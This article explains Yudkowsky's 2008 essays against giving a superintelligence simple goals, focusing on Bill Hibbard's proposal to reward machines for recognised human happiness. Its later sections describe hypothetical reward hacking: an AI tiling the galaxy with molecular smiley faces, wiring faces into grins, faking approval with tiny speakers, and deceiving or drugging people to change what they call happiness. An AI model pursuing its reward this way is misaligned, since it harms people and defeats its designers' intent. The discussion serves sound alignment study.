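# The 2008 essays against simple proposals for friendly AI, and how their objections have held up

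## What were the essays, and what proposals did they attack?

Between 2007 and 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, published a series of blog essays that argued against giving a simple, well-meant goal to a machine far more intelligent than any human. Such goals included making people happy, granting their wishes and producing human smiles. He held that a machine with any goal of this kind would cause a catastrophe just by pursuing it, without malice. His main target was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to teach machines to recognise human happiness and then reward them for causing it.

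### Friendly AI and superintelligence

In 2008 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the institute aimed to lower the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to improve themselves would do so repeatedly and soon far surpass human intelligence.

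The essays appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers. In 2008 the two also debated there how fast an intelligence explosion would probably be, and Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's posts later moved to a successor site, LessWrong. He wrote them quickly and in sequence, and they rely on links to one another.

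"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's own term, capitalised to mark it as technical. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he used it for an AI whose actions are benevolent, and tried to describe a design that would produce one. He later disowned that document's ideas but kept the term, which refers to what a system does once it is powerful, not to a pleasant manner. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of positions posted on 11 December 2008, he maintained that no English phrase like "make people happy" could describe a Friendly AI's values, and that programmers should not write in their own favourite ideas. He wanted the values to come from a procedure that works out, roughly, what human beings would want after full reflection, and then acts on whatever those wants have in common. The essays mostly attack other proposals and contain little about how anyone would build this.

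"Superintelligence" also meant something far more capable than a human genius. In Yudkowsky (2006), a draft book chapter on AI risk, the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human, and a superintelligence lies far beyond that dot. It is better than humans at persuasion, long-range strategy and inventing technology, as well as at mathematics and chess. The essays assume that such a machine could rearrange matter on a very large scale, and several of the disasters they describe depend on this assumption.

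### Learning, reward and utility

Hibbard's proposal, and the attack on it, use three ideas from machine learning and decision theory.

Suppose an engineer wants a program that tells smiling faces from frowning ones. Nobody can write down the rule in terms of pixels, so the engineer uses supervised learning. This means collecting photographs, labelling each one "smile" or "not smile", and running an algorithm that adjusts a large formula, such as a neural network, until its outputs match the labels. The resulting formula, called a classifier, also gives answers for new photographs. The labels alone do not determine those answers, because many different formulas agree on every training photograph and disagree on others. Which formula the algorithm produces depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one generalisation rather than another.

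Reinforcement learning has no labelled right answers. A program acts, a number comes back, and the algorithm strengthens whatever tendencies led to high numbers. The number is the reward. It can come from a game score, a sensor or another program. In the usual formal statement the learner tries to make the expected total as large as possible, with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones:

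expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ slightly below 1.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. This separation makes the framework appealing to someone who wants to design the motives.

A utility function is a different object. It assigns a number U to each possible outcome in the world, and an expected utility maximizer picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability:

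EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome).

Suppose U counts smiles. Telling jokes is certain to produce a thousand smiles, while an outlandish plan has a one per cent chance of producing a billion. The plan's expected score is ten million and the jokes' is a thousand, so the maximizer chooses the plan. The plan's strangeness doesn't lower its score unless U contains a term for strangeness.

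The difference between a reinforcement learner and an expected utility maximizer matters once a machine can tamper with its own reward. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a later paper from Yudkowsky's institute, notes that an agent built only to maximize expected reward may hijack the source of the reward, whereas a utility function can attach value to states of affairs themselves. Hibbard proposed a reinforcement learner, but when Yudkowsky (2008) parodied the idea in *Magical Categories*, he described a classifier hooked up to an expected utility maximizer and didn't mention the change.

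### What Hibbard proposed, and where

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that rules would fail. All laws need interpretation, including Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, and Hibbard worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Learning instead relies on values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, and in animals these values come from emotions. Hibbard therefore proposed that designers choose the emotions of intelligent machines so that "their primary, innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans".

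Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire this learned recognition permanently into a more intelligent machine as its source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. Machines can also learn to forecast, as investors' programs forecast prices, so the machine's predictions of future human happiness could serve as reward too, along with predicted measures of quality of life such as health and wealth.

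The quotation in *Magical Categories* omits the forecasting and the next paragraph, in which Hibbard warns against reducing the machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness, because that might reward behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where they need it. He wanted machines to have no values in their own interest. Hibbard had therefore already published one perverse solution of the kind found throughout the essays. But the column gives no method for turning a mother's love into a reward signal.

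Hibbard also imagined a different kind of superintelligence from Yudkowsky's. Its essential ability was to hold close relationships and simultaneous conversations with billions of people, while the one in *Magical Categories* has its own nanotechnology. It is easier to believe that Hibbard's machine would keep pleasing people to see them smile, which may be part of why the two men talked past each other.

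Yudkowsky twice overstated the standing of the venue where Hibbard's proposal appeared. In an email of 6 June 2006 he wrote that Hibbard had published the passage in a peer-reviewed AI journal, and *Magical Categories* repeats "peer-reviewed" as a reason to think the target is not a straw man. The publication was *Computer Graphics*, the quarterly of SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Hibbard wrote a regular column for it called VisFiles, normally about the visualization of scientific data. He calls the 2001 piece a column in its first sentence, and he counts it as one of the series in *Goodbye*, his farewell to VisFiles readers (Hibbard, 2003).

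Nelson Beebe's (2017) bibliography places it on pages 11 to 13 of the February 2001 issue, between an article on emotion in computer games and one on visual thinkers and Nobel Prizes. The same issue carries a history of a drafting program and a report on the work of SIGGRAPH's public policy committee. Beebe calls the publication a journal, but it served as SIGGRAPH's newsletter. ACM's *Author Contributions*, a general notice to newsletter contributors, makes printing conditional on the editor's acceptance, and formal refereeing of a standing column would be very unusual. The publication was certainly not an AI journal. The mistake could have arisen because the title *Computer Graphics* also covered the proceedings of the annual SIGGRAPH conference, a serious research venue.

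The slip barely weakens the claim that Hibbard meant what he wrote. The column summarised a book draft, *Götterdämmerung* (2001), and the academic publisher Kluwer published his *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) says that he repeated and cleaned up the idea in a 2004 symposium paper and a 2008 journal article. He adds that the column was mainly about the politics of safe AI and described the technical solution only informally. That is a reasonable defence, and it reflects how he differed from Yudkowsky. Hibbard thought the hard part would be getting society to require machines that love people, while Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to build one.

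### From a book chapter to the essays

Their quarrel began before the essays. Hibbard's list of his writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, includes a May 2003 critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI and a December 2005 critique of its theory of collective volition.

In 2006 Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković were editing. When asking for comments, Yudkowsky described the AI chapter as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. In that chapter, Yudkowsky used Hibbard's passage as the example of "technical failure", meaning a goal system that does not do what its programmers think it does, and asked whether the galaxy would be tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

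Hibbard objected, and Yudkowsky explained his choice of target in an email on 6 June. The book's editors had asked him to quote specific people. Most of those who held the view had voiced it only in conversation or on mailing lists, and he thought it unfair to hold an email written in thirty minutes to the standard of a publication, so he had searched Hibbard's articles for something to cite. He would have liked to use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematically exact model of an ideal agent, as his example, but it needed too much explaining. He also offered to link to any response in a footnote. Hibbard put his reply online that month, and Yudkowsky thanked him, among others, for comments and criticisms in the draft of 31 August.

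Oxford University Press published the chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). That August, *Magical Categories* repeated the argument on the blog and analysed Hibbard's objection that a molecular smiley face would not fool a competent recogniser. Hibbard gave up his 2001 proposal in 2012, but because of a different flaw. That December, his paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* won the Singularity Institute's prize for the best safety paper at a conference on general AI, and he became a research associate of the institute.

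Besides the smiles proposal, other essays criticize happiness as the only value, wishes, and machines that only answer questions, often without naming an opponent.

| Date | Essay | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* | People value discovery, freedom and much else for its own sake, so happiness cannot stand in for everything they want. |
| November 2007 | *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* | A wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares the wisher's values, because any short statement of the wish leaves out something that matters. |
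| June 2008 | *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* | Human minds fill a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, so claims about what every mind would want are almost never safe. |
| August 2008 | *Anthropomorphic Optimism* | People expect natural selection, or an AI, to choose solutions they would approve of, because the others do not come to mind. |
| August 2008 | *Unnatural Categories* | Some categories have boundaries that depend on what their users value, so the plain facts about a new case do not settle it. |
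| August 2008 | *Magical Categories* | Labelled examples of happiness or goodness will not convey to an AI the concept that its designers have in mind. |
| 30 August 2008 | *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness* | A general description of a good result leaves a powerful AI free to reach it in ways that nobody wanted. |
| 31 August 2008 | *Dreams of Friendliness* | Plans for a harmless AI, such as one that only answers questions, quietly assume that it shares the human sense of an acceptable answer. |
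| 29 January 2009 | *Value is Fragile* | A future that human values do not shape in detail would hold almost nothing worthwhile, since losing even one value can spoil the rest. |

### Six separate objections

The posts make at least six separate arguments, though they refer to each other so often that they can read as one. Some of the arguments can fail while others stand, and different kinds of evidence bear on them. *Magical Categories*, for example, makes two within a single page. It first argues that the AI would learn the wrong idea of a smile. It then supposes that the AI has learned exactly the right one, and predicts that people would still end up with their faces wired into permanent grins.

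1. Examples of happy people do not determine what a trained recogniser will count as happiness in situations unlike its training. This is a claim about learning algorithms, and experiments can test it.
2. Greater intelligence does not repair a bad goal. A machine may understand perfectly well what its builders meant and still have no reason to act on it.
3. Adding exceptions does not make a simple goal safe, because the list of things people care about is too long for anyone to write out in advance.
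4. Happiness would be the wrong sole goal even for an AI that understood it perfectly. Here the dispute is about ethics, and no measurement of a neural network could settle it.
5. People forecast badly what an optimizer will do, since they search only among the solutions they would like. That is a claim about human psychology, and Yudkowsky drew his evidence for it from the history of biology.
6. The space of possible minds is vast, so the fact that humans have a certain motive is no ground for expecting it in a machine. How much this implies depends on which minds engineers actually build.

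## Why would an AI trained on smiling faces not learn to want happy people?

Yudkowsky set out his case against teaching an AI its goal by example in *Magical Categories*. The title is his name for a mistake: expecting a short word such as "good" or "smile" to carry everything the designer needs the AI to do. The essay is conversational and doubles back on itself, but its argument runs roughly like this:

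1. A designer gives the AI a finite set of examples and labels each one positive or negative.
2. Many different concepts agree with all of those labels and disagree about things outside the set.
3. The AI's inductive bias therefore decides which of these concepts it learns.
4. The boundary of the concept the designer has in mind depends on the designer's values, including values that played no part in the labelling.
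5. A superintelligence will meet, and can build, things unlike any of the training examples.
6. So good results in training are no guarantee that a superintelligence will sort those new things as the designer would.

The conclusion is fairly modest, and getting from it to a galaxy tiled with tiny smiley faces requires the further assumption that the AI is a maximizer. If a photo app mistakes one strange object in a billion for a smile, the error hardly matters. But a maximizer that can easily make that object in bulk will aim only to make more of it.

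### Counting the concepts

In machine learning, a concept is a rule that classifies every possible example as positive or negative. Each additional possible example doubles the number of such rules, so there are a huge number of them even for very small pictures.

An image two pixels wide and two pixels high, with each pixel either black or white, can take 2^4 = 16 forms. A concept classifies each of the 16 images as positive or negative, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts. If ten of the images are labelled, 2^6 = 64 concepts fit the labels, because each of the other six images could still be positive or negative. For any unlabelled image, 32 of these concepts classify it as positive and 32 as negative. A learner with no preference among concepts therefore has no basis for predicting the next label, even after seeing ten of the 16 possible images. Each further label halves the number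 of remaining concepts, so it takes all 16 labels to narrow them to one.

Yudkowsky's own case is a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side:

- pixels: 256 × 256 = 65,536
- possible images: 2^65,536
- possible concepts: 2^(2^65,536)

The number of possible images alone has 19,729 digits, and an unbiased learner would need a label for every one of them.

Real learners manage with far fewer examples because they never consider most concepts. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* explains this with an example adapted from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, in which a program has to learn which days are good for tennis. Days differ in their sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy) and in temperature, humidity and wind, which have two values each. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 concepts. If the program considers only rules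 that either require a particular value for an attribute or ignore that attribute, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind", there are just 108 rules, plus one that rejects every day. The difference grows with the number of attributes. For days with forty two-valued attributes, the restricted program might need only 64 examples, if each one eliminates half of the remaining rules, while an unrestricted program would need over a trillion.

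Under this restriction, the program can never learn "sunny or warm", because no rule of the permitted form expresses it. If that is the true rule, extra data will not help. Such a restriction is one form of inductive bias. Yudkowsky concluded that learning "is nearly all inductive bias", because bias rules out far more concepts than evidence does.

The arithmetic is correct and establishes the second and third steps of the argument, but not that any particular learner has a bad bias. Later critics have objected that a count of possible concepts does not predict which one a learner will choose.

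### Two datasets

Yudkowsky next replaced the pixels with a short list of things. In the training set, three smiles are labeled positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car are labeled negative. The AI then becomes a superintelligence and encounters eleven new items, including galaxies, nanofactories (machines that build objects molecule by molecule) and two "molecular smileyfaces".

| Items | Training label | Sorting the designer wants | Rival sorting |
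|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles 1 to 3 | + | + | + |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | − | − | − |
| Smile 4 | none | + | + |
| Two new frowns, two new cats | none | − | − |
| Two galaxies, two nanofactories | none | − | − |
| Two molecular smileyfaces | none | − | **+** |

Both sortings match the training labels perfectly. So do 2,046 others, because each of the eleven new items could be accepted or rejected, giving 2^11, or 2,048, possible sortings. Most of those would be bizarre, such as accepting one galaxy and rejecting the other. The rival sorting in the table is more worrying because a smiley face does look like a smile, and a learner that prefers simple rules about shape could easily learn it.

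Yudkowsky gave an earlier version of the two lists in a June 2006 email replying to Hibbard, with dogs as the negative examples instead of frowns. Without frowning people among the negatives, "any human face" would fit the labels as well as "smile". The frowns in the 2008 version rule out that concept, which is how more data ordinarily helps. They don't rule out a concept that includes molecular smiley faces, because the training set contains no examples of that kind.

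Hibbard had objected that a competent recogniser would not be fooled by such a picture. Yudkowsky agreed that any program can tell a photograph of a person from a smiley face, since the pixels differ, but he denied that this settles whether both count as a "smile". An image of 65,536 pixels has no 65,537th bit that marks it as a positive example. The label comes from somebody's concept, which the AI has to guess.

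### Why "smile" is an unnatural category

Yudkowsky accepted that a learner will find many everyday concepts on its own. Dogs, for example, resemble one another in many ways at once, so any learner trying to predict its surroundings will eventually pick them out. But in a companion essay, *Unnatural Categories*, he argued that this isn't true of the concepts people use to state what they value.

His example is poison. It would be hard to tell which of hemlock, cyanide, carrots and water are poisons just by looking at them. Poisons share an effect on the human body, which one could test by giving somebody a dose and seeing whether they died. So "poison" is a complicated category but still a testable one, provided everyone agrees on who counts as dead. If one poison withered a kidney, and another destroyed nearly all of the brain but left enough to keep the body breathing in a hospital bed,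 most people would call only the second fatal. Both destroy an organ, and people could predict the effects of each without drawing a line between them. They draw it there because they care much more about their brains than about a spare kidney.

Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of the person drawing it. He thinks moral argument exists to draw and redraw these boundaries, and he does not consider such categories worthless or merely relative.

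What counts as a smile depends on what the classification is for. The word is probably clear enough for sorting holiday photographs, and most people asked to classify paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling. Hibbard used it to specify what a superintelligence should bring about, and for that purpose neither a painted smile nor a molecular one counts. He found this obvious, but according to Yudkowsky it was obvious only because Hibbard knew what he wanted the machine to do.

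Even paperclips would cause trouble in this role. An office worker who is unsure whether something is a paperclip can try it on some paper. That test would not settle the question for someone who valued paperclips for their own sake and wanted a universe full of them. If it had never occurred to this person that a paperclip could be a few molecules wide, the training examples would not cover size, and the AI might fill the universe with clips that the person would have rejected after some thought.

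Yudkowsky also objected to having the AI ask people for approval. He ended *Unnatural Categories* by hinting that "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'" are categories too. He was more explicit in the comments under *Magical Categories*, where he pointed out that people react well to cocaine, and to arguments whose flaws they haven't noticed. An AI that learns what makes people say yes will learn those causes along with the legitimate ones, because it would predict badly without them.

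Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim with the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with catastrophic brain damage. Her husband and her parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube, and she died in 2005 after doctors removed it. Yudkowsky imagines training an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking it whether ending Schiavo's life support is murder. In ancient Greece, nobody went on breathing for years with most of the brain gone. The people labelling the pictures never had to decide whether being alive meant breathing or having a mind, because the two went together. The question therefore didn't affect their labels, so the AI can't learn the answer from them, however much it studies them.

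Schiavo's case poses a worse problem than smiley faces do. Hibbard already had a firm opinion about molecular smiley faces and could have labelled some if he had thought of it. But people who knew the same medical facts about Schiavo disagreed bitterly, and many had to work out a view on the spot, so the designer had no settled concept for the examples to convey.

The claim is right about pictures but less convincing for a learner with richer material. The Greeks also wrote at length about souls, persons and which lives are worth living. A learner that had studied those arguments could reason from them about new cases, even without labels to mark where to stop.

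### The neural network and the tanks

Yudkowsky used a story he had heard in several versions to show that a learner can pick the wrong concept without anyone noticing. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and tested it on the other half. It classified every test photograph correctly. The Pentagon then ran its own tests and found that the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

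Holding back half of the photographs was good practice, since it would have exposed a network that had simply memorised its training examples. But it could not expose this error, because the held-back photographs had the same weather. Such a test predicts future performance only if future cases come from the same source as the training cases. Engineers now call a difference between the two distribution shift.

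Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be fact, and it almost certainly isn't. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman traced it back to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which calls it a "legend" and cites no source. A book Hubert Dreyfus published the same year repeats the passage almost word for word but leaves out "legend". The Dreyfus version also reverses the weather in Yudkowsky's, with the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud.

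Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, has collected dozens of tellings of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They differ on nearly every detail, including the decade, the army, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that about half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, someone had presented a network trained to detect tanks. Fredkin suggested at the meeting that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he didn't claim that anybody had checked.

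Branwen guesses that the speaker was presenting work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a tank recogniser for aerial photographs at the company Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Their method seems to have first reduced each photograph to edges, which discards overall brightness, so it probably could not have made the mistake in the story. Kanal said it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why no success was published to counter the rumour. The reconstruction is plausible, but it remains a conjecture because Fredkin did not name the speaker.

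The logic of the argument in *Magical Categories* doesn't depend on the story being true. A finite set of labels fits many concepts whether or not the story happened. But the story also encourages the belief that real learners often learn the wrong concept and that competent people fail to notice, and this belief needs evidence from real systems. Branwen lists several cases, including a well-documented one from the laboratory of the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. Students there photographed insects in alcohol one species at a time, and the classifier learned to tell the species apart by the pattern of bubbles, which changed from day to day. In later experiments, researchers have deliberately caused systems to learn the wrong categories.

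Branwen also thinks that a modern network would be unlikely to learn to detect the weather instead of the tanks. Engineers routinely brighten, darken, crop and distort their training images at random so that a network learns to ignore such changes, and they usually start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs. This is a fair objection to the story but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's argument, because the engineers are supplying inductive bias by hand. They have to know beforehand which differences don't matter, such as brightness when the task is to detect tanks. Random cropping teaches a network that the size of a face in the frame is irrelevant, which is sensible for photographs but doesn't help exclude a face a few molecules wide.

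Yudkowsky had made a related point in his 2006 email to Hibbard. If the Army had wanted a weather detector and had supplied the same photographs with the same labels, a network that learned to find tanks would have been the failure. In the comments on *Magical Categories*, one reader objected that some concepts are better than others even when all of them fit the data, and that the simplest is the obvious choice. Another replied that it is hard to say whether "tank" or "cloudy" is simpler, and that an anti-tank unit and a solar power company would want different answers anyway. A preference for simplicity rules out bizarre concepts but does not reliably choose between two sensible ones.

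### A wrong boundary and a wrong goal

Everything so far concerns a recogniser that misclassifies what counts as a smile. Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky sets that problem aside and supposes that training has worked. The AI's concept now covers exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would label a smile and excludes everything else, including molecular smiley faces.

While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it does. Once it is a superintelligence with its own nanotechnology, it can produce more smiles in other ways. In Yudkowsky's version, it tears off people's faces, wires them into permanent smiles and starts making copies. The recogniser correctly classifies these faces as smiling, because each has the expression that Hibbard would call a smile. But the AI is now producing smiles without the happiness that used to come with them.

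Hibbard could fairly object that he never asked for smiles. He meant his recogniser to detect happiness, and one that accepted a face on a wire would be a bad recogniser. But this objection treats the failure as a classification error instead of a wrong goal. The wired faces show a faulty recogniser if the designer meant to teach "happiness", and a faulty goal if he meant to teach "smile".

The designer has trouble finding a concept that is both easy to learn from photographs and safe to maximize. A narrow concept such as "smile" is comparatively easy to learn, but maximizing it would be disastrous. A safe concept has to exclude faces wired into smiles, drugged contentment and whatever else a powerful machine might try, which makes it close to "good". Photographs are least able to convey the boundary of that kind of unnatural category.

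Better data can correct a wrong boundary, up to a point. Labelling some molecular smiley faces as negative examples rules out that rival concept, and varied examples rule out many rivals at once. If a recogniser keeps learning after its release, people can also correct its mistakes as they appear. Hibbard had already accepted continued learning by 2006. Continued learning works as long as people notice each mistake and can still correct it. Data won't help with cases that nobody has imagined, or with cases like Schiavo's, on which the labellers disagree.

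Better data about smiles can't fix a wrong goal, because the recogniser already identifies smiles perfectly. The designer could label wired faces as negative, but that would mean going back to teaching the harder concept instead of "smile". Branwen argues more generally that a system that keeps learning tends to correct biased data, since its own errors supply new examples. If the reward is wrong, however, a better algorithm only pursues the wrong thing more effectively.

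One of the essay's comparisons has held up poorly. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of building a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now judges positions with a trained neural network, though it also searches through possible moves. Learning from examples has proved much more powerful than he implied. Chess is still a favourable case, because its rules determine who has won without anyone having to make a value judgement.

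### Beyond labelled examples

Yudkowsky concluded that solving the problem would require methods other than induction from examples that people have labelled or "human-generated intensional definitions", in which somebody writes down the conditions a thing must meet to count as good. He said the deeper answers were beyond the scope of the essay, so *Magical Categories* explains only what won't work.

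In his email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs information beyond the new items themselves to classify them as its designer wants. Labels can supply some of it, but they reflect only what the designer knew and thought of at the time. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out how the designer would have labelled the examples if they had known more or thought faster. He connected this with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, his name for the procedure that determines what people would want after full reflection. The AI would then treat the labels as evidence about a person's judgement, and its target would be an improved form of that judgement.

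In the comments under *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could get most of the information it needs about morality by observing humans. But observation would not supply the step from what people approve of to what they would approve of if they knew the facts and had time to think. He expected that step to be fairly short, and thought programmers could build it in directly or with a manageable amount of further training. Neither the essay nor the email contains a method for doing so, and someone would still have to define what counts as "what the designer would have decided".

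## Would a superintelligence not know better than to count a picture as a smile?

Many people respond to the galaxy of tiny smiley faces as Hibbard did, by objecting that a machine clever enough to rebuild a galaxy would surely know that a smiley face a few molecules wide is not a happy person. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this on public mailing lists for ten days in June 2006, and later writers have repeated many of their points.

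Yudkowsky made an earlier version of the smiley-face objection in May 2003. He wrote that an AI trained to value happy expressions could get what it valued from "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that it would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with them.

### The exchange of June 2006

Hibbard opened on 5 June with three complaints about the draft book chapter. First, it followed the passage from his column with the story of the Army's tank network, although he had never suggested using a network like that. Second, it assumed a poor recogniser, when anybody able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that read faces and voices better than people do. Third, it criticised an idea he had replaced in 2004.

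Yudkowsky answered the next day that the tank story illustrated a general fault of supervised learning. He argued that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, would have made the same mistake, and that people call the mistake stupid only because they compare it with what they wanted. He said that proposing a better recogniser was no more helpful than saying that Friendly AI needs only a computer program and calling the choice of program an implementation detail.

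He also explained why supervision would not catch the error in time. A weak AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can label one "not a smile". Once the AI can make them, people's frowns are far outweighed by the vast number of objects that register as smiling. He thought Hibbard was imagining an AI that reads its own code and hands it back if something looks wrong, but wrote that "the AI *is* the code," so there is no separate reader to object.

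On 7 June Hibbard asked what Yudkowsky was claiming. If the claim was that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, Hibbard said, Yudkowsky should quote the researcher Eric Baum's book *What is Thought?* instead of Hibbard. If the claim was that it could, but always ended badly for people, Yudkowsky should show this in general or at least attack a strong version of the idea. Hibbard then described a version in which the AI would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human and keep relearning how to do so. It would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that killing miserable people gained it nothing. It would average happiness, so that it had no motive simply to change the number of people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long term, and how people affect one another.

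Yudkowsky dismissed this, with reason, as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", because all the other safeguards depend on the recogniser. Suppose a happy face counts as +1 and an unhappy one as −1. If eight billion people are all miserable, the average is −1. If the recogniser also accepts molecular smiley faces and the AI makes eight trillion of them, the average rises to about 0.998, though nobody feels any better. Hibbard's strong version rules this out by assuming a recogniser as good as a human, which was the point in dispute.

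Yudkowsky never gave the general demonstration that Hibbard had asked for. He said that under his own model of intelligence, reinforcement learning could not be a sufficient basis for intelligence, and that the model was very difficult to explain. Hibbard could fairly complain that this gave him nothing to examine.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

In his message of 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished two abilities that the word "recognise" can refer to. Discriminating between two images only requires comparing their pixels, while classifying them requires a rule about which differences matter. A greengrocer and a botanist can both tell a tomato from an apple, but they disagree about whether the tomato is a fruit. More computing power lets a superintelligence apply its rule faster and to more things, but does not replace that rule with the one its designers had in mind.

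Hibbard replied on 15 June and accepted that his wording should describe an AI that classifies as people do, rather than one that recognises accurately. But he thought the missing information was easy to find. People constantly rely on shared classifications to understand each other, and they agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent learner rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do, though he allowed for borderline cases on which no machine could match everybody.

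This is his best argument in the exchange. Yudkowsky's example gives the learner a fixed list of labels, then a list of new objects and nobody to ask about them. A learner that lives among people can keep asking, and greater intelligence does help it work out what they mean from what they say and do. So the claim that computing power cannot help is strong if the learner has only photographs, but much weaker if it can study people.

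Hibbard was less convincing when he insisted that reinforcement learning is a framework and not an algorithm. He was right that the term covers any system that learns from reward, and he even counted evolution and the scientific method as examples, so one bad neural network can't discredit all of it. But the breadth of the framework is no reassurance. Any algorithm the engineers choose will push the reward up, and Yudkowsky worried that a high reward might not mean a good outcome.

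Hibbard stated his objection most sharply in his online summary, *Reply to AIRisk*. He argued that Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. He called these assumptions contradictory and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

A superintelligence built to the 2001 column's design could still count a picture as a smile, because the design keeps its knowledge of people in two places. One is the recogniser, and the other is the model of the world that the machine uses to predict what will happen. The world model improves as the machine becomes more intelligent, but the recogniser stays as crude as it was when the engineers permanently fixed it. The machine could therefore predict that people would be horrified by a galaxy of smiley faces and still get its highest reward from making one,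 much as a person who knows that a sweetener contains no sugar still finds it sweet.

Hibbard's objection is stronger when the recogniser improves along with the rest of the machine, and he had proposed such a design by 2006.

### Two layers of learning

In a short 2004 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard split the AI into two sets of learning processes. One set, the recogniser, learns to identify humans and tell whether they are happy. Its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises as human. The other set learns how to act, and its reward is human happiness as the recogniser currently defines it. Hibbard compared this with social life, in which people care about one another's expressions and keep learning to read them.

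The paper makes human happiness the only reward for outward behaviour. It weights long-term happiness heavily so that the machine does not cause later misery for the sake of immediate pleasure. Hibbard left the details of these values to a political process, because otherwise companies would build machines that valued profit and governments machines that valued power.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between this and the 2001 proposal. That judgement was too hasty, because a recogniser that keeps learning addresses his own complaint that the labels stop before the dangerous cases arise. His better answer was to replace the smiley faces with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" If agreement trains the recogniser, an AI can fake agreement just as it can fake smiles. Hibbard answered that email almost line by line, but beneath this passage he did not address the speakers and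 only repeated that he had never endorsed neural networks of the kind Yudkowsky meant.

He did have a partial answer available. The 2004 design counts agreement only from recognised humans, so a speaker's chirping would count only if the recogniser mistook the speaker for a human, and living people are still correcting the recogniser's errors.

An AI does not need speakers, however, if it can get the same words from real people by deceiving, drugging or altering them. When someone on a mailing list suggested that the AI would switch on everybody's pleasure centres, Hibbard replied that people do not recognise that condition as long-term life satisfaction. They don't at present, but in the 2004 design "happiness" means whatever people agree to call happiness, so a machine that acts to obtain this reward has a reason to change what they agree to.

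### Hibbard's change of mind

*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) is an exchange of letters from April to July 2012 between Hibbard and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute. They discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Hibbard restated his earlier position that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser agreed that it could learn this, but answered that "capability does not imply motivation".

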